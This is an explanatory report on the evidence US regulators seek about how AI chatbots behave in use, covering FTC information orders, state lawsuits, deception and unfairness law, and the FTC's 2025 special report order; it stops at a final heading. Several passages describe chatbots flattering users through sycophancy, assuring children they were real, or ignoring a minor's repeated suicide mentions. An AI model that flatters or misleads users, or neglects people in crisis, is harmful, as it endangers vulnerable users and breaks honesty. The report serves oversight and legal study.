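# What evidence regulators expect about how AI products behave in use

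## Why regulators ask for evidence from products in use

An AI chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Companion chatbots are designed for friendship, entertainment or emotional support. People also use general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, for these purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from Congress's audit agency. Experts warn in the same briefing that general-purpose chatbots are not designed to give mental health advice and can be dangerous when people rely on them for it.

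A company's design documents are a poor guide to how its product behaves in use. Regulators still ask for written policies and pre-release test results, but they now also want evidence of production behaviour, meaning what an AI product does with real users after release. Most of the published demands come from the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general issue them. The FTC is the federal agency for consumer protection and competition. State attorneys general are the chief legal officers of their states and enforce state consumer protection laws. Neither needs an AI-specific law to act, because general rules against deceptive and unfair business practices already cover chatbots.

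Many of the authorities' allegations concern particular conversations. Kentucky has sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people chat with invented characters. Its complaint cites a minor who mentioned an intention to commit suicide more than 50 times, while the service neither notified her parents nor tried to connect her with help. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), written by O'Melveny lawyers for Bloomberg Government, describes the case. Conversation records might show whether that happened, which a safety policy cannot do. Companies can hold a great many of these records. When Character.AI went bankrupt, the planned sale of its platform included private chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them in minors' names, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General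 Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

### From model to product

A modern chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from a great deal of text and uses them to generate replies. Developers usually train the model further on human feedback. People rate or compare candidate replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so this training can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

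The company then builds a product around the model. It writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message and which the user normally doesn't see. It adds filters that can block a reply or replace it with a crisis helpline. Many of these filters are classifiers, automated systems that label conversations or users. Many products also have a memory, which stores details from earlier conversations and feeds them into later ones, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. The interface is everything the user sees and touches, including the character's name and face, the age check at sign-up, and the notifications meant to bring the user back.

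Any of these parts can change what the user gets. The same model can flatter more under one system prompt than under another, and a good filter can catch a reply that would look alarming in a test of the model alone. GAO says sycophancy has no universal off switch. Companies have to adjust system prompts, reward signals (the scores that steer training), how context is framed and other settings, and users have to change their own settings or prompts.

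A test of the model alone leaves most of this out. It may also consist of short, prepared exchanges, whereas a real user can return every night for months to a product that remembers earlier conversations. The product also changes, so a test result may no longer apply a few months later. The research firm Mathematica notes in *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots* that developers update models so often that researchers studying their effectiveness struggle to keep up.

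Tests can also be too small to catch rare failures. Suppose a harmful reply turns up in one conversation out of every 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905), even if the test conversations were a perfect random sample of real ones. A product with 10 million conversations a day would produce that reply about 1,000 times a day.

Pre-release testing is still useful. A tester can stage a dangerous situation without putting anyone at risk, and can run two versions of a product on identical inputs, which is hard to do with live users. Production records are also limited, because they contain what users typed but not what they did afterwards. In its 2025 study of chatbots and children, the FTC asked companies how they measure, test and monitor for negative impacts "before and after deployment".

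### What each instrument can compel

Authorities have several ways of getting evidence, and they differ a good deal in force.

A warning letter does not compel a company to act, but a company that has received one will find it harder to claim later that it did not know of the problem. In August 2025, for example, a coalition of 44 attorneys general wrote to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others about sexual conversations between chatbots and children, as the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). Notice has a precise legal effect in one situation, which the FTC (2025) explains in a memo on its own powers. Once the agency has ruled in a contested case that a practice is unfair or deceptive, and has issued a final order, it can seek civil penalties from other companies that knowingly do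 the same thing. It usually proves their knowledge by showing that it sent them the ruling or a synopsis of it.

An information order compels a company to submit a sworn report for a study. The FTC issues these orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act and can require written answers to specific questions about a company's business, conduct and practices. The recipient may petition to have the order narrowed or withdrawn. A company that fails to answer gets a notice of default and, if it still hasn't answered after 30 days, owes a penalty for every further day. Seven companies received orders about chatbots and children on 11 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). The FTC can use such orders for studies with no specific law enforcement purpose, and it did so here. Even so, it may publish parts of what it learns and may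 share confidential material with other enforcement agencies, subject to assurances of confidentiality.

An authority that issues a civil investigative demand is investigating possible violations and may sue. The FTC's consumer protection staff must use this kind of demand, rather than an ordinary subpoena, to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. Both can compel existing documents and oral testimony, but a civil investigative demand can also compel written reports, answers to questions and physical objects. A recipient that objects can petition the full Commission, and the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. States issue their own versions under state law and often call them subpoenas. A group of states sent one to OpenAI in June 2026 (Goddard, 2026, *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*), and the FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic that October, according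 to the Axios reporter Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.

In a lawsuit, which a judge oversees, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, and the authority can seek remedies as well as information. Kentucky is seeking a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits. The FTC can sue in federal court or bring a case before its own administrative law judge. A company that settles an administrative case may sign a consent agreement without admitting liability. Once an FTC order is final, each violation exposes the company to a further civil penalty. Settlements can also change a product. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

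Attorneys general care whether a company's promises are binding or voluntary. Character.AI had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some chatbot features before its bankruptcy case reached the states. In October 2026, a coalition of 40 attorneys general objected in that case that the restrictions were incomplete and not compulsory, and that a future buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

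Under a standing duty to report, the law sets what a company must report and when, even if no regulator has asked for the information or suspects the company of anything. The penalty for failing to report depends on the law. Some reports are due on a schedule, and others are due after a particular event. Curi reported that in October 2026 a federal task force co-chaired by the FTC's chairman announced an industry-wide mandate to notify and remedy AI incidents immediately.

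### August 2025 to December 2026

In little more than a year, authorities went from sending letters to filing lawsuits. By the autumn of 2026 they were using several tools at once, sometimes against the same company. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. The suits had shared counsel and long identical passages, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compare them in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida had already sued the company in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026).

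| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about chatbots and children | Iowa Attorney General's Office |
| 11 September 2025 | The FTC sends information orders to seven companies | Bloomberg Law |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" | Bloomberg Government |
| Early 2026 | Kentucky sues Character Technologies, the first state action against an AI chatbot | Bloomberg Government |
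| Early June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | ABC News |
| 12 June 2026 | A coalition of states serves OpenAI with a subpoena | Goddard |
| Summer 2026 | The FTC opens an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies | CBS News |
| August 2026 | Meta settles with nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media | Fortune |
| 14 October 2026 | The FTC sends civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Curi |
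| 14 October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | Bernard and Hendrix |
| 14 October 2026 | 40 attorneys general file a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy | Illinois Attorney General's Office |
| 24 November 2026 | 42 attorneys general oppose the sale of Character.AI's chat histories | California Attorney General's Office |
| 1 December 2026 | Date set for the Character.AI auction | California Attorney General's Office |

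### Request, duty and proof

What a regulator requests can differ from what the law requires a company to hold and from what would persuade a court. For example, when the FTC asks how a company monitors for harm after release, including in conversations about suicide, the company must answer truthfully. The question does not by itself oblige the company to have monitored anything. "We have not measured this" can be a complete answer, though it could look bad if quoted in a complaint.

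Duties to hold evidence can come from laws on specific products and from a company's own advertising. California requires providers of companion chatbots to warn users that the chatbot is artificial and to adopt protocols that reduce suicide risk, so a provider needs to be able to show that its protocol exists and is in use. A company that advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers takes on a further duty, because US advertising law expects it to have evidence for a factual claim, called substantiation, before making it.

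In an ordinary civil case, the state carries the burden of proof, so the company does not have to prove its product harmless. But a company that has not measured how its product behaves in use is poorly placed to respond when the state produces 50 messages from one child's account. A written crisis policy would satisfy a request for policies and might help meet a legal duty, but it would do little to persuade a judge that the product followed the policy in that child's conversations.

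The evidence the FTC needs also depends on the action it is taking. To file a complaint, the FTC needs only "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law. To win money for consumers after an administrative order, it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. To begin writing a rule for a whole industry, it must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent". The same set of conversation logs could easily be enough to support a complaint but fall well short of what the other two actions require.

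A company that wants to know the evidence standard (the kind, quality and amount of evidence needed to support a claim before a given regulator or court) has to infer it from demands, laws, complaints and settlements. Each is a partial guide. Demands show which subjects a regulator considers relevant but not how much evidence would satisfy it, and many never become public, because FTC investigations are generally confidential until a complaint. When the Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general about the June 2026 subpoena, none had replied by the time ABC News ran the story. Complaints contain one side's allegations. Settlements are negotiated, and Meta's bound only Meta. Laws bind everyone they cover but vary from state to state. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly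 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance while doing little to protect children.

These sources give few numbers. The FTC's list of topics for its 2025 orders contains no acceptable rate of harmful replies, and the legal tests in its enforcement memo use phrases such as "substantial injury" and "likely to mislead". The agency sometimes publishes its reading of the law in advance, but the proposed AI policy statement on which it sought comments in July 2026 concerns political bias rather than harm to users, as reported in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). Approved products could also show what evidence is enough, but the Food and Drug Administration, which authorises medical devices, had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026, according to GAO.

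A threshold would also need an agreed method of measurement, and researchers doubt that one exists yet for some of the most serious harms. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) lists the evaluation of chatbots in mental health contexts as a gap and considers current methods too simple. A company that reports a low rate of harmful replies should therefore expect questions about how it counted them.

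## Deciding which legal test the evidence must meet

The evidence needed depends on the legal claim. If a company advertises a companion chatbot as "safe for teens", a regulator could challenge the advertisement as deceptive. It could also challenge the chatbot itself as unfair, with or without the advertisement, and the family of an injured teenager could sue over the chatbot's design.

The side that sues normally has to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it must show that its claim is more likely true than not. This is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal cases. The preponderance standard applies to each element of a legal test separately, so strong proof of harm can't make up for missing proof of cause. When the FTC decides a case itself, a company that appeals can't count on a fresh look at the facts, because the court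 must accept the FTC's findings of fact if evidence supports them, according to the FTC Act on govinfo, the federal government's site for legal documents.

### Deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three elements:

1. A company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers. The FTC does not have to show that it actually misled anyone.
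2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. If the company is targeting a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC presumes this for express claims and for claims that significantly involve health or safety.

The FTC treats materiality and injury as the same thing, so a deception case needs no separate proof that a child came to harm.

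For the teen chatbot, the first step is to establish what "safe" means to the people who see the advertisement. The company may mean that the chatbot filters out sexual content, while parents may think it will also respond properly if their child mentions suicide. If reasonable consumers could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. A survey of parents and teenagers would be good evidence of what they understand "safe" to mean, and logs or tests could then show whether the chatbot behaves as they expect.

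A disclaimer may not help much, because the FTC judges the whole advertisement and accurate small print does not necessarily correct a false headline. The agency generally does not pursue obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, so a company could probably call its chatbot the friendliest in the world. A claim that the chatbot is "safe" is harder to dismiss as a boast, because parents may rely on it when deciding whether to let a child use the product.

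A company can also deceive consumers by omitting information. Kentucky alleges that Character Technologies failed to disclose that its chatbots could assure children that the chatbots were real, according to Bloomberg Government. The FTC presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the information to evaluate the product. A company's own monitoring is therefore relevant. For example, an internal report of harmful replies to 14-year-olds would be very damaging if it were dated a month before a "safe for teens" campaign.

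### Substantiation

Under its policy statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so a company can break the law with a claim that turns out to be true. The FTC can charge a company with making a false claim, making a claim without adequate evidence, or both in the alternative. The date of the evidence matters only to the charge of inadequate evidence.

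If the advertisement mentions a level of support, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that much. Otherwise the amount depends on six considerations, which the FTC calls the Pfizer factors after a 1972 case:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

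A "safe for teens" claim requires stronger evidence because the consequences of a false claim could include a child's death. The fairly low cost of running simulated conversations and sampling logs the company already holds also raises the requirement. Expert opinion is less helpful because experts still disagree about the testing methods.

For claims about health or safety, the FTC generally expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence". This means tests or studies that qualified people have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods experts in the field accept as accurate. If a company claims that a product treats or prevents a health problem, the FTC will usually want randomised controlled trials in people. A company that advertised its chatbot as reducing teenage anxiety would probably need such a trial.

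"Safe for teens" is also a safety claim, but a trial with a few hundred participants would be a poor way to detect rare harms. Better evidence might combine staged crisis conversations, a random sample of real conversations with teenagers, and clinicians' judgments of both. The company could also make a narrower claim, such as "blocks sexual role-play on accounts registered to under-18s", which is much easier to substantiate than "safe".

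The FTC may consider evidence gathered after a claim was made when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, whether the earlier evidence was adequate, and how broad an order should be, but it does not let a company replace an inadequate file with an entirely new one. In court, the company generally has to identify the evidence it relied on, and the FTC then has to prove that evidence inadequate. A test report dated before the claim is therefore more useful to the company than a better one produced after the FTC demands evidence.

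### FTC cases on AI performance claims

Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing found 53% on general-purpose content, according to the National Law Review. The training data may explain much of the gap. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that Workado said it had trained the tool on a range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that it had used only academic abstracts and ChatGPT output. A chatbot company could make a similar mistake by testing its product on adults' conversations and advertising it to teenagers.

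The FTC (2025) charged that Workado's accuracy claim was false or misleading, or was unsubstantiated when the company made it. The FTC made its order final in August 2025. According to CyberScoop, the order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim about effectiveness. The order binds only Workado, but by the same reasoning, a company that changes its model every few weeks could need new evidence to keep "safe for teens" on its website.

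Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to schools. It advertised that they would ignore harmless items and cut staffing costs by 70%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which was then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate was 50%. The scanners could catch more weapons or raise fewer false alarms, but customers wanted both at the same setting. A classifier that detects suicidal messages has the same trade-off, so a company that reports how many of these messages its classifier catches should also report how many harmless conversations it interrupts.

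According to a statement by Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, a second count against Evolv concerned a test report that the company had advertised as validation by a "fully independent third party". Companies need evidence for claims about who tested a product as well as for claims about the results.

The FTC can also bring a case without a measured failure rate. IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias, and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. In its December 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the training images came from about 100,000 people and that the company lacked evidence for its bias claim. The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service it called a "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer.

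All four companies settled, so no court decided how much evidence would have been enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard for AI performance claims was still developing and would probably require information about how a model was trained and tested. These cases also mostly concern things that are easier to measure than safety. It is fairly clear when a detector has mislabelled an essay, but two psychologists may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply to an unhappy teenager was harmful.

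### Unfairness

Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. An unfairness case doesn't depend on anything the company said. The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision.

The test is narrow partly because Congress thought the FTC had gone too far with an earlier proposal, which also concerned children. In 1978 the FTC proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary foods on children's programmes. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts that the Washington Post's editorial board mocked the plan as a "great national nanny" and that Congress cut back the agency's powers. The FTC set out its three-part test in a policy statement in 1980, and Congress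 put it into the statute in 1994.

In that statement, the FTC wrote that substantial injury usually means lost money, though health and safety risks can also count. Emotional harm ordinarily does not count, except perhaps in an extreme case with clear tangible injury. Evidence that a chatbot left teenagers feeling lonely would therefore be weak on its own, while records of self-harm or hospital treatment would be much stronger. An injury can also be substantial if it does a small harm to many people or raises a significant risk of concrete harm, so a low rate of harm isn't a complete defence.

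The company might argue that parents could have avoided the injury by turning on parental controls. It would need to show that parents knew about the controls, could use them without much trouble and got real protection from them. If only 3% of parents had ever opened the settings page, the argument would look weak. The 1980 statement gives two examples that fit chatbots well: sellers who withhold critical performance data or never generate it, and sellers who exert undue influence over highly susceptible buyers. The FTC also recognised that consumers could in theory hire experts to test every product, but this may be too expensive to be practical.

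The last part of the test compares the harm a practice causes with its benefits. A company could present evidence that teenagers learn from the chatbot or use it to find help, and the FTC would also have to consider what a remedy would cost. The most useful evidence concerns the particular practice under challenge. If the complaint is that the chatbot sends messages at midnight to bring users back, the company should show the benefits of those messages, because the chatbot's other benefits would remain without them.

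### Where state law differs

State consumer protection laws often borrow the language of section 5, and many direct courts to consider how the FTC and federal courts have read it. The test for deception is therefore similar in most states, but the test for unfairness varies more. Sawchak (2012) criticized North Carolina courts for relying on a list of adjectives they usually could not explain, and urged them to adopt the federal requirement that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. Illinois courts use an older set of factors, including whether a practice offends public policy and whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous.

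The legal test can change which documents matter. The FTC stated in 1980 that it had never relied on unethical conduct as an independent ground for finding unfairness and would not do so in future. In a state that still considers unethical conduct, emails in which managers joke about a safety warning could help prove unfairness directly. States can also combine legal theories. Florida pleads deception, public nuisance and breach of a duty of care in its suit against OpenAI, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

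### Product liability and negligence

Product liability and negligence cases are usually about what happened to a particular person. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their injury. Foreseeability is central, because a company need not guard against a danger that no reasonable company would have anticipated. User complaints, incident reports and letters from attorneys general can show that the company had reason to expect the harm.

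A product liability claim is based on a defect in the product, which can lie in the design or in a failure to warn. In many states, someone who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In California, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the company may instead have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

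Companies often create evidence of alternative designs by testing one version of a product against another. Suppose the teen chatbot gives a harmful reply in 10 of every 10,000 crisis conversations, and a stricter filter cuts that to two but wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless conversations. The injured teenager's lawyers would use the test to show that a safer design existed, and the company would respond that the filter interrupts harmless conversations. If the company had rejected the filter after testing it, its reasons at the time would matter a great deal. Rejecting it because users spent less time in the app would weaken the company's defense.

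Causation is usually the hardest part to prove. Suppose three in every 1,000 teenagers who use the chatbot harm themselves in a year, compared with two in every 1,000 similar teenagers who don't. The chatbot then accounts for about one-third of the users' cases ((3 − 2) / 3 ≈ 33%), so it is probably not the cause of any given case. The rate among users would have to be more than double the rate among non-users for the statistics alone to meet the "more likely than not" test. Some US courts have applied a similar rule in cases about drugs and chemicals. A teenager's own conversations and medical history could greatly raise or lower the probability that the chatbot was the cause. It is especially difficult to prove that a chatbot caused a harmful belief.

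Another question is whether a chatbot is a "product", since product liability law developed around physical goods. Garcia v. Character Technologies is a mother's suit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida let its product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it. Under that approach, a claim about a weak age check is more likely to proceed than one about an offensive opinion from the chatbot.

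### The FTC's July 2026 proposal on chatbot answers

The FTC has proposed applying the law of deception to AI answers themselves. On 1 July 2026 it issued a draft policy statement on companies that steer an AI system towards undisclosed objectives that users would not expect. President Trump had ordered the statement the previous December, and the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to request comments. The draft mainly addresses ideology, but it also covers "other objectives", according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). It might therefore apply to a chatbot that a company has secretly designed to flatter users so that they keep talking.

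The proposal focuses on what a company designed its product to do. Errors that result from the limits of the technology generally do not raise the same concern, so a log of wrong answers would be weak evidence by itself. System prompts, training instructions and reward signals would be better evidence, because they can show what the company was trying to achieve. A company could reduce its risk with a disclosure prominent enough to change what users expect. For the teen chatbot, that is a reason to tell users plainly that it withholds some accurate information from minors, such as information about drugs.

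The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has no formal effect yet. The official record still listed it as proposed at the end of August, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would carry little legal weight, since a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as the law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). Comments on the draft were mixed. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agreed that consumers deserve to know when a system's objectives differ materially from what they expect, but thought parts of the draft departed from the FTC's usual analysis.

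### The companies' main defences

Companies can argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech. This defence offers little help with a false "safe for teens" claim, because false or misleading advertising has no constitutional protection. It is stronger against a government that wants to control the answers. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the FTC's proposal would make the agency a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. The ACLU (2026) argues that some uses of AI are protected speech or editorial activity and others are not.

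Courts can demand strong evidence when a law restricts speech to protect children. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court wanted proof that the games caused harm, but California's studies showed at most a correlation between the games and small effects on aggression. It is unclear whether courts will require the same proof for laws that restrict chatbots. The judge in Garcia was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court decided the question.

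Platform immunity comes from section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It fits social networks better than chatbots, because the company's own system writes a chatbot's replies. A company might still invoke it where users create the characters or supply the harmful material. Even then, it may not cover claims about the product's design. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because their claim concerned the company's own design rather than anything a user had posted.

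Under federal pre-emption, federal law overrides conflicting state law. In its July proposal, the FTC argued that a state law such as Colorado's AI Act is pre-empted where it conflicts with the federal scheme, for instance by pushing companies to alter accurate answers without telling users. EFF replies that the FTC cannot displace state AI laws that Congress has left in place. A pre-emption argument would be of little help to a company accused of falsely advertising a chatbot as safe for teens, because the FTC Act prohibits that too.

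## Reading a regulator's demand item by item

A company usually has to answer a demand for records long before a court applies any of these tests. The fullest public example is the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, which seven chatbot companies received in September 2025. Mufarrige (2026), director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, lists them in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

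### What the order contains

The order has 23 numbered requests, which the FTC calls specifications. Each company had 45 days from service to file its report. Most specifications cover the period from 1 January 2022, eleven months before ChatGPT's release, until the company has fully complied. Five specifications, on rules, age limits, user behaviour, research and settings, have no time limit. An official who prepared the report or supervised its preparation must swear to it, and the company can face penalties for filing a false report.

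| Specifications | Subject | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authors | The people who prepared the response |
| 2–6 | The company | Structure, owners, finances, websites, and how many staff work on safety, testing and engagement |
| 7–10 | Products | Features, revenue, usage, claims made to users, and decisions about sexual conversations |
| 11 | Development before release | Models, training, system prompts, filters and safeguards |
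| 12 | Assessment before release | Metrics, thresholds, results and approvals for each version |
| 13–14 | Monitoring after release | Detection methods, and safeguards tested, added or removed |
| 15–16 | Rules and enforcement | Content rules, age limits, and a log of harmful outputs and rule violations |
| 17 | Complaints | Monthly counts, the complaints themselves, and concerns raised by staff |
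| 18–21 | User behaviour and research | Studies, user settings, and how minors use the product |
| 22 | Personal data | What the company collects, keeps and shares |
| 23 | Other documents | Anything else the company relied on to prepare its answers |

Small differences in wording greatly change how much work a demand involves. If the FTC asks for documents "sufficient to show" something, the company can choose a set that establishes the point, but a request for "all" documents requires it to search for every one. "Describe in Detail" is a defined term that requires a written account including each material change since January 2022, such as a change to a crisis filter, with its date and the reason for it.

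### The definitions

The definitions set the scope of each question. An "AI Companion Product or Service" is a generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. That covers general-purpose chatbots as well as products sold as companions. An "Output" includes messages sent outside the app to bring a user back, so notifications count.

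A "Negative Impact" is "any actual or potential adverse effect" related to the product's outputs, usage, design or software. It includes the effects of excessive use, so if a teenager talks to a chatbot until 4 a.m. every night, the lost sleep could count even if every reply was harmless.

The FTC also asks about "Common Complaint Topics", the ten most common subjects of complaints, excluding technical glitches and anything the company already treats as a negative impact. This limits how much a company could shorten its answers by classifying very little as a negative impact. If parents complain often enough that a chatbot encourages secrecy, the company has to report on it whether or not it considers this harmful.

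A "Mitigation Measure" is any rule, protocol, strategy or action designed to make a negative impact rarer or less severe. The examples include retraining a model, time limits, parental controls and automatic referrals to a suicide helpline.

"Research" includes focus groups, surveys, analyses of user behaviour and A/B tests, in which a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. Product teams run A/B tests constantly but may not think of them as research, so a search limited to the safety team would miss many. The definition also covers outside studies that the company knows about and has accessed. A paper on chatbot dependence that an employee downloaded in 2023 could therefore be part of the answer, along with its date.

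The age breakdown is less thorough. The FTC separates children under 13, teenagers, minors as a whole and young adults aged 18 to 24, but puts everyone aged 25 or over in one group, so a company could answer every question without revealing anything specific about 80-year-olds. Scott and Gillibrand (2026), the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's committee on ageing, wrote to the FTC in February 2026 with concerns about older adults and people with disabilities.

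### What the FTC asks about behaviour

The questions about release decisions are among the most demanding. For each version with materially different features or accuracy, the FTC asks which negative impacts the company looked for, what main metrics and thresholds it used, how it chose those thresholds, which safeguards it considered, and what job title the person who approved the release held.

Suppose the company behind the "safe for teens" chatbot ran 2,000 staged crisis conversations before a release in March 2025 and required the chatbot to give a helpline number in at least 95% of them. The chatbot did so in 96.1% and failed in the other 78. A full answer would give all these figures, the reason for choosing 95%, and what the company did about the 78 failures. A dated document showing that the company set the threshold before it saw the results would also help, since a threshold chosen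 afterwards proves very little. The FTC does not say whether 95% is good enough.

The company must explain how it detects negative impacts after release, such as with classifiers, human reviewers or a complaint system. It must also give the job titles, expertise and professional credentials of the people involved. The regulator can then see, for example, whether engineers with no clinical training wrote the definition of a suicidal message.

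The FTC then asks for details of each output that the company has associated with a negative impact and each user message that broke a rule: the date, the user's age group, the type of problem, any action or penalty, and any safeguard the company introduced in response. This log could be very large. If a product has 10 million conversations a day and its classifiers flag one in 1,000, the log would grow by 10,000 conversations a day, or 3.65 million a year.

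The log also depends on how closely the company monitors its product. A company with sensitive classifiers will report more harmful outputs than one that barely monitors its product, so the more careful company could look worse. Each company should therefore explain how a case gets into its log and separate raw classifier flags from cases that a person has confirmed. The companies' answers may still be hard to compare, because each may have its own categories of harm and the order lets each company define a chat session.

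A separate specification covers sexual content. The company has to describe how it decided whether to allow sexual conversations, how those decisions affected what minors saw, and how common sexual outputs were in each age group. This is the only specification that requires the prevalence of one named type of content. The order does not name sycophancy or delusions, although both fall within "Negative Impact" if they can harm users.

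For complaints about outputs, the FTC wants monthly counts by topic and age group, and monthly counts of how many the company escalated, investigated or resolved. With ten topics, five age groups and the 46 months from January 2022 to October 2025, the first table could have 2,300 entries for one product. The company must also count reports that a user may be a child, or that a minor has been or may be harmed. It must also produce the actual complaints on these subjects, with identifying details removed. The FTC can use them to check whether the company put a complaint about self-harm in a vague category such as "content quality".

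The same specification requires all documents about concerns raised by employees, agents or contractors, including the company's analysis and any safeguards it considered in response. The FTC voted 3–0 to issue the orders, and Commissioner Holyoak wrote separately about reports that employees might have warned that their companies were not doing enough to protect young users. A concern might appear in a formal report or in a chat comment the day before a launch.

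The FTC asks about safeguards that a company considered but did not adopt during development, in each assessment before release, in monitoring after release and for age checks. The company has to give its reasons, which are hard to reconstruct three years later. A short note from the time, such as "filter B rejected: blocked 4% of homework questions, caught no additional crisis messages", would be much more convincing than an explanation written for the FTC.

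### The study's results so far

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the study. In June, about nine months after the orders went out, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that he expected to release the report in 2027. He said that these studies usually take about five years, and that the agency had chosen a small number of companies so that the report would not be outdated when it came out. He also said that the companies were cooperating and that data was already arriving, which suggests that the process continued past the 45-day deadline.

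Companies should treat the study as connected to enforcement. The FTC can use what it learns to open investigations or assist existing ones, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025), and it had been investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT since 2023. Ferguson told MLex that the companies' material would show what consumers expect of chatbots, which would help the agency judge whether the companies' claims are false. He also wanted to understand the market before bringing enforcement actions.

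### The states' letter of December 2025

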